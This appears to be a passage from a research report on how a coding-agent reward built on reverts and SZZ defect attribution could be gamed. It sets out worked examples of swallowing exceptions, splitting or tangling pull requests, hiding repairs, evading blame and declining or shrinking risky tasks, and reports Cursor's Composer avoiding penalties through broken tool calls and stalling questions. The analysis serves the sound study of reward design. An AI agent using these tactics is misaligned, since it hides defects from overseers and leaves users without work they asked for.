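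Defective code can run every day and go unreported if the program appears to work. Swallowing an exception has this effect, as does returning a plausible default value, such as a shipping cost of zero when the lookup fails. A crash, by contrast, stops the user, and the error message often points a developer to the faulty line.

In the payment example, suppose the agent drops the retry but doesn't catch the timeout, so the customer sees an error page. If every timeout leads to a report, λ is 0.2 a day, discovery within the window is almost certain, and the average reward under R is −8.98. Catching the exception raises the average to 0.70, a gain of almost 10, while removing every possible defect from the live-path fix would gain only 0.48. Yet the error page is arguably better for the shop, because no goods ship without payment and the first complaint prompts a repair.

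*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies a production system built around language models in which 67 automated checks passed for months without running their code. The code was in the wrong field of a configuration file, so the program that ran the checks found nothing in the field it read, executed empty code and recorded a pass. The maintainers discovered this only when they added a new check, deliberately broke what it was supposed to monitor, and saw the check still pass. The case shows that making failures quiet can delay their discovery, but not that a coding agent would choose to do this.

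The closest evidence on agents comes from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which presents a scanner for code that hides its own failures. The study compared 955 files attributed to coding agents with 955 human-written files, matched by language and size. The scanner found 263 exception-handling problems in the agent files and 185 in the human files. Counts were similar for scattered fallback behaviour (33 and 35) and for return values that don't distinguish an error from an empty result (30 and 32). The data therefore support a difference in swallowed exceptions more than a general tendency to hide failures.

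Parris designed the scanner around his own hypothesis, and he notes that some of the patterns it flags are intentional and harmless. The comparison is also observational, so the two groups of files may come from different kinds of software. He suggests that human raters penalise crashes more than wrong answers, and that training on their ratings therefore teaches models to suppress errors. That incentive would be similar to the one under R, which also penalises visible failures more than hidden ones. He has not tested this explanation, so the error suppression doesn't count as behaviour observed under a similar reward.

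Agents can also suppress errors too broadly. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark that follows software through successive changes, describes a compiler that wrongly reported one kind of error inside certain blocks of code. The human developers exempted only the known false alarm, but the agent suppressed the error across all block expressions, which would also hide real mistakes. The paper reports a common pattern in which such patches pass the tests but leave structural problems that automated evaluation does not detect. It gives selected examples but does not count how often agents do this.

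### Whether agents foresee their own defects

An agent would have to know about a particular defect to hide it on purpose. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents anticipate defects. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request introduced a defect and the second fixed it. The agent receives the project as it stood before the first pull request, with a description of the task that doesn't mention the defect. The researchers then run the tests for the original task and the tests that came with the fix.

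Eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases on average, but they completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 24.5% of cases. When five of the models received a description of the defect and a request to repair it, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, so they could usually write the repair but had not seen that it was needed.

The study also sorts the defects on two scales that match the choices in this section. A language model assigned the labels based on the code, tests and discussions.

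| Scale | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Loud | The program raises an unexpected exception or crashes |
| Detectability | Silent | The program returns a wrong value, or an exception that should appear does not |
| Reach | Broad | The defect appears with default settings or in mainstream use |
| Reach | Narrow | It needs one niche setting, platform or function |
| Reach | Rare | It needs at least two unusual conditions together |

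The rarest condition needed to trigger a defect determines the defect's reach. An optional setting that many people use does not make a defect narrow. If the evidence doesn't show how common a condition is, the judge must label the defect narrow and mark the label as an estimate.

A fixed rule then combines these labels with the defect's impact to give its severity. A defect that makes a feature produce wrong results on a narrow path is minor if it is loud and major if it is silent. Under R, however, a silent defect is less likely to be penalized. A defect that stores false data is at least major regardless of its reach. The swallowed payment timeout would qualify because it records unpaid orders as paid.

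Of the 212 defects, 129 were silent, and agents avoided these less often. Models both completed the task and avoided the defect in 18.5% of cases with loud defects and 12.5% of cases with silent ones, and ten of the eleven models did worse on silent defects. Tasks with silent defects were also somewhat harder to complete, but that does not explain the whole gap, because among completed tasks about 29% avoided a loud defect and 21% a silent one. Patel and colleagues give no results by reach, so the study does not show whether agents are worse at foreseeing defects on rare paths.

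Most of the benchmark's pairs come from SZZ. When the researchers checked SZZ against 376 cases where maintainers had named the change at fault, about 34% of the changes it proposed were wrong. Screening by language models cut this to about 8%. The benchmark also contains only defects that someone found and fixed, so the quietest ones are missing. Even so, the median gap between the original change and the fix was 88 days, and a 30-day window would have missed more than half of these defects.

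The low scores suggest that most of an agent's quiet defects are oversights. Prompting can improve an agent's foresight somewhat. An instruction to look for unstated edge cases raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.4% to 31.6% and that of Claude Opus 5 from 24.5% to 32.5%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 17.0% to 13.7%.

Agents with poor foresight can still game the reward. An agent that wraps every external call in an error handler will hide some defects it never knew about. If those changes get higher rewards on average, training will strengthen the habit.

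### Innocent explanations

Much of this code is good practice. A feature flag, or feature toggle, is a switch that lets a team merge unfinished code, try it on some users and turn it off without a new release. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) counted 603 toggles added to Kubernetes, which manages large groups of servers, over about eight and a half years. GitLab, a platform for software teams, gained 3,442 in about five years. In such projects, a reviewer might well ask an agent to put a risky payment change behind a toggle.

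Toggles also tend to outlast a 30-day window. The median time from adding one to removing it was 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 days in GitLab. The code may have started running much sooner, because teams often switch a feature on for everyone well before they delete the toggle. R depends on how soon after the merge the code starts to run, which Tërnava did not measure.

Catching exceptions can be equally sensible. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, includes a review guideline to turn expected failures into suitable fallbacks without swallowing unexpected exceptions. For example, it is reasonable to show a page without the shop's product recommendations if they fail to load, but not to record a payment that may not have happened.

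Extra exception handling can also prevent real failures. *AdaptAgent* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that adapts existing code. In 106 places, the system added exception handling that the human version lacked, and in 44.8% of them the addition prevented an exception that occurred in the human version. This supports the view that agents add handlers because handlers are useful. But a handler can prevent an exception without producing the right result, and by this measure the swallowed payment timeout would also be a success.

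Agents may also learn to write untested handlers and swallow exceptions from the code and advice they train on. The agents in these studies already do both, although as far as is publicly known, none of them trained on reverts or attributed defects. A swallowed exception in one pull request is therefore not evidence of gaming.

### Separating gaming from habit

An experiment could separate the two by training several copies of the same model on the same tasks and varying only the penalty for a revert or attributed defect. Each task would need to allow several solutions, as the payment bug does. The tasks have to stay fixed because a move to easier or less used parts of the project would also change the mix of edits.

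For each copy, the researchers would measure how often its edits run, how many new options are off by default, how many callers still use the old path, and how many handlers hide a failure. With no penalty, the three payment changes all earn 1. Each extra point of penalty lowers the average reward by 0.048 for the live-path fix, 0.030 for the caught exception and 0.0006 for the disabled option. If the copies are gaming the reward, they should shift further towards the disabled option and the caught exception as the penalty rises. If they write such code out of habit, the mix should be roughly the same at every penalty level.

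A shift toward low-exposure code would not by itself show gaming, because a higher penalty is also an honest reason for caution. A careful developer facing one might also put more changes behind toggles. The researchers would therefore need a count of defects that does not depend on exposure, for instance from tests that run rare paths and trigger failures. If edits shifted while defects per change stayed the same, the higher reward would come from hiding defects. If defects per change also fell, at least part of the gain would be real.

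Another control would be to train another copy with a penalty for every defect those tests find, whether or not a user has encountered it. Hiding a defect from users would then bring no benefit, so the shift should disappear if gaming caused it and remain if it came from a habit learned earlier.

An easier first step may be to change what a model believes about its evaluation without training it on real outcomes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a coding guide that requires a full exception-handling structure and explains that developers look for it when they review AI-generated code. Researchers could write two similar documents, one describing a penalty for all defects and the other a penalty only for defects traced within 30 days. If a model handled the payment bug differently depending on which document it had read, it would be responding to the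 penalty rather than just following a habit. This would not show that training on R produces the same response.

No public study has reported any of these experiments for a penalty like R, so the shift towards rarely executed code and quiet failures remains a prediction based on how the reward is calculated.

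## Splitting, mixing and moving changes to escape attribution

In the payment example, the agent kept most of its reward because few people encountered or reported the defect. An agent can also lose little reward for a defect that is obvious to everyone. R attaches each penalty to one change, so the agent's score depends on how it divides its work into changes and on whether the tracing method finds the right one.

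### One task, five pull requests

Suppose a task has a 0.3 chance of introducing one defect serious enough that the maintainers revert the pull request containing it. A pull request earns 1 if they leave it in place and −3 if they revert it. This is R with c_r = 4 and no penalty for attributed defects.

If the agent does everything in one pull request, its average reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2. If it splits the same work into five pull requests and puts all the risk into one, four earn 1 each and the fifth averages −0.2, for a total of 3.8. The maintainers still revert something 30% of the time and users encounter the same defect, but the revert rate per pull request falls from 0.3 to 0.06.

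| How the designer counts | One pull request | Five pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over pull requests | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Average per pull request | −0.2 | 0.76 |
| Once per task | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the designer adds up the rewards, each extra harmless pull request earns the agent 1 from the merge term, however large the penalty for a revert. Even if the maintainers always reverted the fifth pull request, the agent would earn 4 − 3 = 1, the same as for delivering the whole task in one flawless pull request. If the designer averages the rewards, the agent gains by spreading one revert over more pull requests, and this gain grows with the penalty.

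Scoring each task once removes the gain from splitting it into several pull requests. The task earns 1 if all of its pull requests survive and −3 if the maintainers revert any of them. Someone other than the agent has to define the tasks, because an agent that files its own issues could split those instead.

Splitting also works only if the pieces can stand alone. If the other four pull requests depended on the faulty one and the maintainers had to revert all five, the total would average −1, which is worse than not splitting.

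Some of the gain in reward is deserved, because a revert removes all of the work in a single pull request but only a fifth of the work when it is split into five. If every piece is equally useful, users keep 94% of the work on average instead of 70%. That improvement is modest compared with the rise in reward from −0.2 to 3.8.

### How agents structure their changes today

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by coding agents with 5,081 by humans. They measured each difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups overlap completely and 1 or −1 when they do not overlap at all. The difference was medium for files touched and lines deleted (both 0.45) and small for lines added (0.28). Agent pull requests were generally smaller and more localised, although those from Claude Code and OpenAI Codex varied more than the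 others.

The largest difference was in the number of commits per pull request (0.54), but its direction is unclear. The paper's text describes human pull requests as having more commits, but its totals (440,295 commits for the agents and 23,242 for the humans) work out to about 18 per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one. A few agent pull requests with very many commits could explain the discrepancy, but the paper does not resolve it.

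SZZ traces a bug to a commit, not to a pull request. If a designer calculated the defect rate per commit, an agent could lower the rate by splitting the same work into more commits, and reviewers would see no extra pull requests.

None of this shows that agents split tasks to gain anything. The study did not group pull requests by task, so it does not show how many an agent opens per task. The agents' smaller changes may reflect smaller assignments. The prediction that an agent would split its work under R comes from how R is calculated.

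### How SZZ loses the cause of a bug

When maintainers fix a bug with a new commit instead of reverting the old one, R depends on SZZ, which can identify the commit that introduced the bug only if the fix changes a faulty line that nobody has edited since the bug appeared.

Many fixes touch no existing line at all. Take the discount code that a customer could enter twice. If the agent never wrote a check for repeated codes, the maintainers can fix the bug by adding one:

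```python
if code in order.codes:
    return order.total
```

This fix deletes no lines, so SZZ has nothing to trace and the agent keeps its full reward of 1. If the agent had instead written a check that treated "SAVE10" and "save10" as different codes, the maintainers would have had to correct the agent's own line. SZZ would trace that line to the agent, and with c_d = 0.5 the reward R would fall to 0.5, which is less than the agent gets for forgetting the check entirely.

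Deletions cause a similar problem. If an agent introduces a bug only by removing lines, it adds no lines that a later fix could change. The build-repair agent that removed validation code made this kind of change.

Sometimes the fix changes a line near the faulty one but not the faulty line itself. Rosa and colleagues describe a fix that modified line 289 of a file when the bug came from a change to line 290. They also describe a developer who simplified an if condition and accidentally dropped its else branch. The fix restored the branch and deleted two lines unrelated to the bug, so SZZ traced those lines.

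The second case also shows that SZZ variants that skip refactorings can miss a commit that introduces a bug while reorganising code. If such a filter classified the simplified condition as a refactoring, it would rule out the commit that caused the bug. An agent could exploit this by making risky changes to logic while renaming or moving the same code.

### Error rates in the Linux kernel

Measuring how often SZZ fails requires bugs whose causes are already known. The Linux kernel has these, because its tagged fixes name the commit at fault. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) ran six SZZ variants on 76,046 such fixes made between October 2013 and November 2022. The table shows the original algorithm's results.

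| Result for the fix | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| SZZ finds every cause | 57.7% |
| SZZ finds at least one cause but misses another | 1.3% |
| The fix only adds lines | 17.5% |
| The cause is in a file that the fix does not touch | 7.2% |
| The cause is elsewhere in the same function | 6.6% |
| The cause is elsewhere in the same file | 5.2% |
| The cause is an earlier edit to the same line | 4.1% |
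| The cause only deleted lines | 0.5% |

For 41% of the fixes, SZZ found no correct cause. The largest group was the 17.47% that only added lines. When Lyu and colleagues counted causes instead of fixes, more than 13% shared no file with the fix. The table's figure is lower, at 7.2%, probably because each fix appears in only one row, so a fix that only adds lines to a different file is counted with the fixes that only add lines.

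The developers' labels are also imperfect. In a sample of 383 fixes, three annotators agreed that the named commit was clearly the cause in 81% of cases. In most of the others, the commit was a partial fix, had introduced a function that only later became involved in a bug, or was too specialised for the annotators to judge.

In an earlier comparison, Rosa and colleagues used 1,930 fixes from 1,625 projects. For each fix, the developer's message named the commit at fault. They tested the variants on the 1,115 fixes written in eight common languages. The next table compares the two studies. Low precision means that SZZ blames commits that did not introduce the defect, and low recall means that it misses commits that did.

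| SZZ variant | Kernel precision | Kernel recall | Earlier precision | Earlier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Skips comments and formatting | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Picks the largest candidate | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Picks the latest candidate | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

In the kernel, precision and recall were between 0.40 and 0.60 for all six variants. Recall was lower than in the earlier study, partly because fixes that only add lines are about twice as common in the kernel as in Rosa's data (17.5% versus 8.9%). Excluding the fixes that SZZ by design cannot trace raises the original algorithm's recall in the kernel from 0.58 to 0.71.

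For 311 fixes, every variant that Rosa and colleagues tested failed to find the cause, so combining the variants would not have helped. The SZZ Unleashed tool found 72% of the causes, but only 9% of the commits it blamed were at fault. For just three fixes, it blamed 72 commits, of which three were at fault. A training system using the tool would have penalized the other 69 for bugs they did not cause.

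These figures make a penalty less likely. When each step after the defect had an 80% chance of success, R penalized 4.1% of the agent's changes. If the tracing step succeeds only 58% of the time, R penalizes 3.0% of the changes, or three in ten of the defective ones.

Language models might improve the tracing. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the message and code of 375 fixes for which SZZ had failed. It found 62% of the causes that a simple lookup of the same function's lines would have revealed, but only 8% of those in another file. Current models would probably do better, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. Screening SZZ's output with language models, as the Foresight-SWE benchmark did, removes many wrong answers but cannot recover a cause that SZZ missed.

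### Moving the blame to someone else

When SZZ misses the real cause, it often blames another commit. If the same policy wrote both commits and both are within their observation windows, the penalty moves from one to the other and the average reward stays the same. The agent gains when SZZ blames a person's commit, a commit whose window has closed, or no commit at all.

Bugs that span several files can produce all three results. Lyu and colleagues describe a commit that modified a constant shared by several kernel files. Each file that used the constant then needed a unit conversion, but the developer missed one, and the later fix changed only that file. In the shop, an agent might similarly start storing prices in pence instead of pounds and forget to update the invoices. The maintainers would repair the invoice code, and SZZ would attribute the bug to whoever last edited that code, perhaps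 a colleague two years earlier.

Later edits to the same line also move the blame. If a colleague renames a variable on a line where the agent made a mistake, the colleague becomes the last person to have changed it. Lyu and colleagues wrote a variant that follows each line back to its first version. It found the cause for 3,115 of the fixes where the original algorithm had failed, including 1,272 where the cause was one commit further back. But these lines had an average of 3.8 commits in their history, so blaming every commit would also penalize many that didn't cause the defect.

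Even a maintainer's revert can have this effect. If maintainers revert the agent's change and later restore it by reverting the revert, the restored lines are attributed to the commit that restored them. Rosa and colleagues found a case in which SZZ blamed a revert and needed a second lookup to reach the real cause.

The choice of variant also affects an agent's incentives. Suppose a fix changes two lines, one last edited in a 5-line commit by the agent and the other in a 300-line commit by a colleague. The variant that picks the largest candidate attributes the defect to the colleague's commit. An agent trained under that variant would have another reason to split its work, because small commits would rarely be the largest candidate. Under the variant that picks the latest candidate, an agent would risk blame by editing code that other people are about to repair.

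An agent has little control over what colleagues do after the merge, but it can choose where its changes leave work for others and whether to write an imperfect check or none. A policy could learn such preferences from the rewards alone, without understanding SZZ. No public study has shown an agent doing so.

### Tangled changes

A tangled change is a commit or pull request that mixes unrelated changes, such as a bug fix and a cleanup of a different file. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites estimates that up to 15% of bug fixes are tangled with unrelated changes and that refactorings make up 19.9% of the lines that bug fixes remove.

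A tangled fix makes SZZ blame changes that did not cause the bug. If the maintainers repair the negative total and tidy the table of shipping rates in the same commit, SZZ blames both the agent and whoever last edited the shipping rates. Likewise, an agent whose code sits in files that people often tidy would receive penalties for bugs it did not write, and R would make those files look dangerous.

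If the designer filters out tangled commits to reduce noise, the commit that caused a bug can escape attribution. Lyu and colleagues list multi-purpose commits among those that some filters discard as candidates for the cause. Under such a filter, an agent could protect a risky edit by mixing it with an unrelated cleanup. Without the filter, the mixed commit remains a candidate, but a person who reads the result still has to work out which part caused the bug. Tangling can also discourage maintainers from reverting a change, because they would lose the useful parts.

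An agent has a further reason to mix tasks when the reward counts merges and reverts in different units. Suppose R gives 1 for each completed task but subtracts 4 for each reverted pull request. Two tasks in separate pull requests, each with an independent 0.3 chance of a revert, earn 2 × (1 − 4 × 0.3) = −0.4 on average. If the agent combines them, the chance of at least one serious defect, and so of a revert, is 0.51, and the average reward is 2 − 4 × 0.51 = −0.04. The agent does better by combining them because it is penalized only once when both tasks are faulty. Applying the penalty once for each faulty task would remove the advantage.

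It is hard to tell how often agents mix unrelated edits into one change. A description that covers only part of the change would be one sign. Ogenrwot and Businge used two language models to score how closely descriptions matched the edited code in meaning. Agents scored slightly higher than humans, averaging 0.94 to humans' 0.93 on one model and 0.83 to 0.78 on the other. This suggests that agents usually describe what they did. But most scores on the first model fell between 0.9 and 1.0 for both groups, so the measure would probably not detect one unrelated edit among many.

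### Repairs without a bug report

A bug counts against the agent only if someone recognises its repair as a bug fix. An unlabelled repair is a later commit that fixes the bug without a bug report and without being described as a fix. For example, the agent might notice the repeated discount codes a few days after the merge and repair them in a pull request titled "Add gift cards".

R would then pay the agent twice. The faulty pull request earns 1, and so does the one that repairs it.

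| Attributed-defect price | One careful pull request | Faulty, then a labelled fix | Faulty, then an unlabelled repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_d = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| c_d = 10 | 1 | −8 | 2 |

At the low penalty, an agent already earns more by breaking something and openly repairing it than by getting it right the first time. Any penalty above 1 corrects this for labelled fixes but not for unlabelled repairs. A higher penalty also increases what the agent gains by leaving the word "fix" out of a commit message. At c_d = 10, that omission saves the agent a penalty equal to the reward for 10 merges.

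Developers often don't link fixes to bug reports, even when they have no incentive to hide them. Only 212 (11%) of the 1,930 fixes that Rosa and colleagues validated mentioned an issue, although each named the commit at fault. Herbold and colleagues, as cited by Lyu and colleagues, found that SZZ misses about a fifth of bug-fixing commits. They also found that about half of the commits SZZ treats as fixes are not fixes, because developers had labelled improvements and other requests as bugs.

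A designer could ignore the labels and classify every later commit by its purpose. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tested this on commits that modified earlier code. It compared automatic classifications with 618 human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38. Three language models scored about 0.7, roughly the level of agreement between two people. In 584 cases, the keyword rules identified a bug fix and all three models disagreed. In 57 cases, all three models identified a bug fix and the rules did not.

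Keyword rules can go wrong by accident. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that a rule searching for "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This created a false difference between the reasons people modified agent code and human code. An agent in training could find such a quirk by chance and keep using it.

The language models were also about as accurate when they read only the commit message as when they also saw the code. That is convenient for researchers, who mostly study honest messages, but in training the agent writes many of the messages. A classifier that relies on them would be weakest where the agent gains most from misleading it. The designer would need to check labels against the code, and ideally against a test that fails before the repair and passes after it.

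How often the agent writes the commit message depends on which commits are counted. People make 87.7% of the commits that modify agent code, but most verified fixes in the 30-day study came from the agent that wrote the faulty change. Devin returns to its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for GitHub Copilot. Of 20 sampled follow-up commits by Devin, 14 were part of the original work, and half of those were the next item in a series of similar pull requests. The samples are small, and several commits come from the same projects.

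Language models labelled about 14–16% of Devin's changes to its own code as bug fixes, compared with about 23–26% of people's changes to Devin's code. Devin may mostly be continuing unfinished work, as the sample suggests, but some of its commits may also contain repairs that their messages do not mention. The labels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A quick repair by the agent is often a good outcome, because nobody is harmed if it fixes the discount code before any customer finds the bug. The problem is rewarding the agent a second time for the repair. If the designer counts the repair as part of the original task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for the finished work whether or not it labels the repair, so it has no reason to leave a bug for later.

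### What counts as surviving code

Some designs reward code that stays in the project instead of tracing bugs. One proposal would score agents by how much of their code survives 21 days. Studies of code survival show how much such a score would depend on the way the designer calculates it.

Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody ever changes. People therefore modified 91% of the added lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

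*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects, while varying nine choices of measurement. Its main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent code and human code are to be modified at any moment. A ratio below 1 means that people modify the agent's code later. For Devin, the result changed from one side of 1 to the other:

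| Choice | First option | Hazard ratio | Second option | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each line counts once | 0.90 | Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Follow-up | At least five months | 0.90 | At least eight months | 1.70 |
| Comparison | Across all projects | 0.90 | Within the same project | 1.06 |
| Tracking | By line number | 0.99 | By following the line when it moves | 1.29 |

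Much of this comes from one pull request, which contains 41.7% of all the lines that Devin added. People modified only 4.8% of those lines. The pull request made Devin's code look durable when the researchers counted each line once, but it was too recent to be included when they required eight months of follow-up. If a reward counted surviving lines, an agent could improve its record the same way, by adding one large block of code that nobody has a reason to edit.

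The study then combined the choices into 88 analyses, 22 of which compared Devin with humans across all projects. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of those 22 found that people modified Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, about as many as when they shuffled the agent and human labels at random. None of the 22 comparisons within projects found a difference, but only 31 projects contained both kinds of code, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. The results for the other agents, mostly Copilot, were more consistent. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and was modified sooner in only one.

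A training system needs one number for each change, so it can't report all 88 results as a researcher can. The correction that mattered most for Devin wouldn't help either, because it widens the margin of error without changing the estimate. A designer would have to compare each change with others in the same project, or the agent might get credit for working in projects where people rarely edit anything.

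Some choices are mistakes, such as tracking lines by number. The study checked 299 lines by hand and found that when this method reported a modification, it was right only 36% of the time, compared with 99% for a method that follows lines when they move. Inserting a line at the top of a file shifts everything below it, and tracking by number treats every shifted line as modified. If a reward relied on this method, an agent could lose its reward for a whole file because a colleague added an import statement.

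### Telling good practice from splitting

Small pull requests are also good engineering practice. Reviewers can read them more carefully, and a revert removes less other work. Developers often ask for a task in stages, and a careful developer would isolate the riskiest step so that it is easy to undo. The same pattern earns 3.8 in the splitting example, so a reviewer cannot tell from one series of small pull requests why the agent split the work.

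In a sensible series, each piece passes the tests and does something that a user or a later piece needs. Pieces that nobody needs, such as renamed variables and reworded comments, are a sign that the agent may be collecting merges. They would also make the total number of changed lines per task grow along with the number of pull requests.

A training experiment could give a clearer answer. Raising the penalty should reveal quiet failures, but it would not work for splitting if the designer adds up the rewards. Splitting a change into five gains exactly 4 at any penalty, so an agent that games the reward would split just as much at every level, and the researchers might mistake the splitting for a habit.

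To test whether a reward causes a model to split its work, researchers should vary the unit the reward counts. They would train one copy of the model with a reward for each pull request and another with a reward for each task, using the same tasks and the same penalty. If the first copy opens more pull requests than the second, the reward for each pull request caused the extra ones. If both copies split their work equally, the splitting has another cause.

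The researchers would also need to count defects per task with their own tests. If smaller changes help reviewers catch mistakes, defects per task should fall as the number of pull requests rises. If only the revert rate per pull request falls, the agent has spread the same bugs over more pull requests.

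## Avoiding risky but valuable work

Besides splitting tasks or disguising repairs, an agent can protect its reward by leaving work undone. It can abstain by declining a task, putting it off with a question, or shrinking it to a safer part. Maintainers cannot revert a change that the agent never made, and the SZZ algorithm cannot trace a bug to it.

### When declining pays more than trying

Under R, an agent that abstains earns 0, because nothing merges and nothing breaks. Let q be the chance that a merged change draws a penalty, and let a penalized change earn −c in total. With a revert price of c_r = 4, as in the splitting example, c = 3. A price of 10 gives c = 9. The average reward for attempting the task is

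(1 − q) × 1 − q × c = 1 − q × (1 + c)

This is higher than 0, the reward for abstaining, only if

q < 1/(1 + c)

An agent that maximises its reward therefore attempts a task only when q is below 0.25 for c = 3, or below 0.10 for c = 9. The chance that reviewers reject the change does not affect this threshold, since a rejected pull request also earns 0.

With c_r = 1, as in the first example of R, the agent loses nothing by attempting a task. Raising this penalty so that the agent can learn from it in training also gives the agent a reason to decline work.

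The threshold does not depend on how much the task is worth to the user. Suppose the online shop has two open tasks. Migrating all payments to a new provider is worth 20 to the shop, and correcting a typo is worth 1.

| | Migration | Typo fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty, q | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Average value to the shop, if a penalized change is worth nothing | 14 | 0.99 |
| Average reward, c = 3 | −0.2 | 0.96 |
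| Average reward, c = 9 | −2.0 | 0.90 |

Under either penalty, the agent fixes the typo and declines the migration, even though the migration is worth about 14 times as much to the shop. Declining would be better for the shop only if it would lose more than about 47 from a failed migration, which is over twice what it gains from a successful one.

An agent that picks its own tasks can avoid difficult work even when the work's q is below the threshold. When c = 3, a new feature with q = 0.2 earns 0.2 on average, which is more than zero but only about a fifth of what the typo fix earns. If the agent has time for only some of the backlog, it will do the typo fixes first.

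The threshold also applies to the chance of a penalty, and many defects never lead to one. With c = 9, the agent would attempt the rare-path edit from the discovery model even if a defect were certain, because the chance of discovery within 30 days is only 0.03. It would decline a busy-path edit if the chance of a defect were above about 10.5%. It would therefore mostly decline work in heavily used code such as the checkout.

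### Cursor's two incidents

The best evidence from a deployed agent comes from Cursor, which trains its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues describe two times when Composer learned to avoid penalties by not doing the work.

In one case, Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call (a command an agent sends to read files or run programs). Composer began to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

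The model could have learned to make broken calls without planning to, although the company describes them as deliberate. Each penalty for a failed attempt probably made valid attempts at similar tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses became more likely, and broken calls were among the few that training never made less likely. In terms of the threshold, a broken call was an abstention that earned 0. After the fix, it earned a penalty, like a failed attempt, so it no longer had an advantage.

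In the other incident, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, however many edits Composer put off. Editing rates fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise them, but Jackson and colleagues do not say what it changed.

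The company that trained Composer reported observing both behaviours in the coding agent, but no outside group is known to have checked its account. The company did not say how often Composer sent broken calls. The penalties came from reactions within about an hour of an edit, so the incidents do not show how an agent would respond to reverts that arrive weeks later. They do show that a production system can accidentally reward abstention through a decision as minor as which examples to discard.

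### How closely models follow the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the same rule in *Honesty Is a Race* by training a small language model on school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer received a fixed penalty. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. They trained separate copies with penalties above and below that value and tested each on 500 new problems.

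| Penalty for a wrong answer | Problems the model declined |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 6% |
| 9.36 | At least 99% (two runs) |

The model with a penalty of 2.93 kept answering because its accuracy rose past 75% during training, the level above which answering earns more reward on average than not answering. With a penalty of 9.36, the model needed 90% accuracy, but it had reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other when it stopped answering.

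The formula treats each task separately, but the trained model did not. At the highest penalty, it declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If a coding agent behaved the same way, a penalty too high for its average task could make it decline the typo fixes along with the migration.

Such a collapse can be hard to reverse. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in models that earn 1 for a correct answer, 0 for refusing and −1 for a wrong answer. The training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early on, many comparisons contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the training reinforces refusing. Once the model always refuses, all the responses earn the same reward, and comparing them no longer teaches the model anything.

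These experiments used questions whose answers a program can check immediately. A coding agent has more ways to respond, and its penalties arrive later and less reliably.

### Smaller and safer versions of a task

Outright refusal is easy to notice. A user is less likely to notice an agent that accepts the task and delivers less of it.

Suppose the payment migration has three parts, each with its own chance of a penalty: new charges (0.05), refunds (0.08) and customers' saved cards (0.20). Together, these make the 0.30 chance for the whole migration. The agent could deliver any of the following in one pull request.

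| What the agent delivers | Chance of a penalty | Reward, c = 3 | Reward, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole migration | 0.30 | −0.20 | −2.01 |
| New charges and refunds | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.26 |
| New charges only | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns the most reward by moving only the new charges, which beats declining the task under both penalties. The shop must then pay two providers, and its staff have to move the saved cards, the part most likely to go wrong. If they introduce a bug, SZZ will probably attribute it to them.

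Scoring each task once removes the gain from splitting it into several pull requests, but an agent could still leave out the risky parts. The task would still earn 1 if its only pull request survived, unless someone checked that the work was complete.

A partial solution can also look like caution. An agent that cannot tell why a payment sometimes fails might add a log message and promise to investigate, or fix only the case in the bug report. Either could be a sensible first step, but under R it earns as much as a full repair that survives, with less risk.

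An agent that can choose its own tasks can avoid core code altogether, for example by writing documentation. Few people file bug reports about user guides, and some SZZ variants skip comments, so documentation mistakes are unlikely to lead to a penalty.

### What agents work on today

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of 7,156 pull requests from five agents that maintainers accepted. Each request had at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator.

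| Type of task | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
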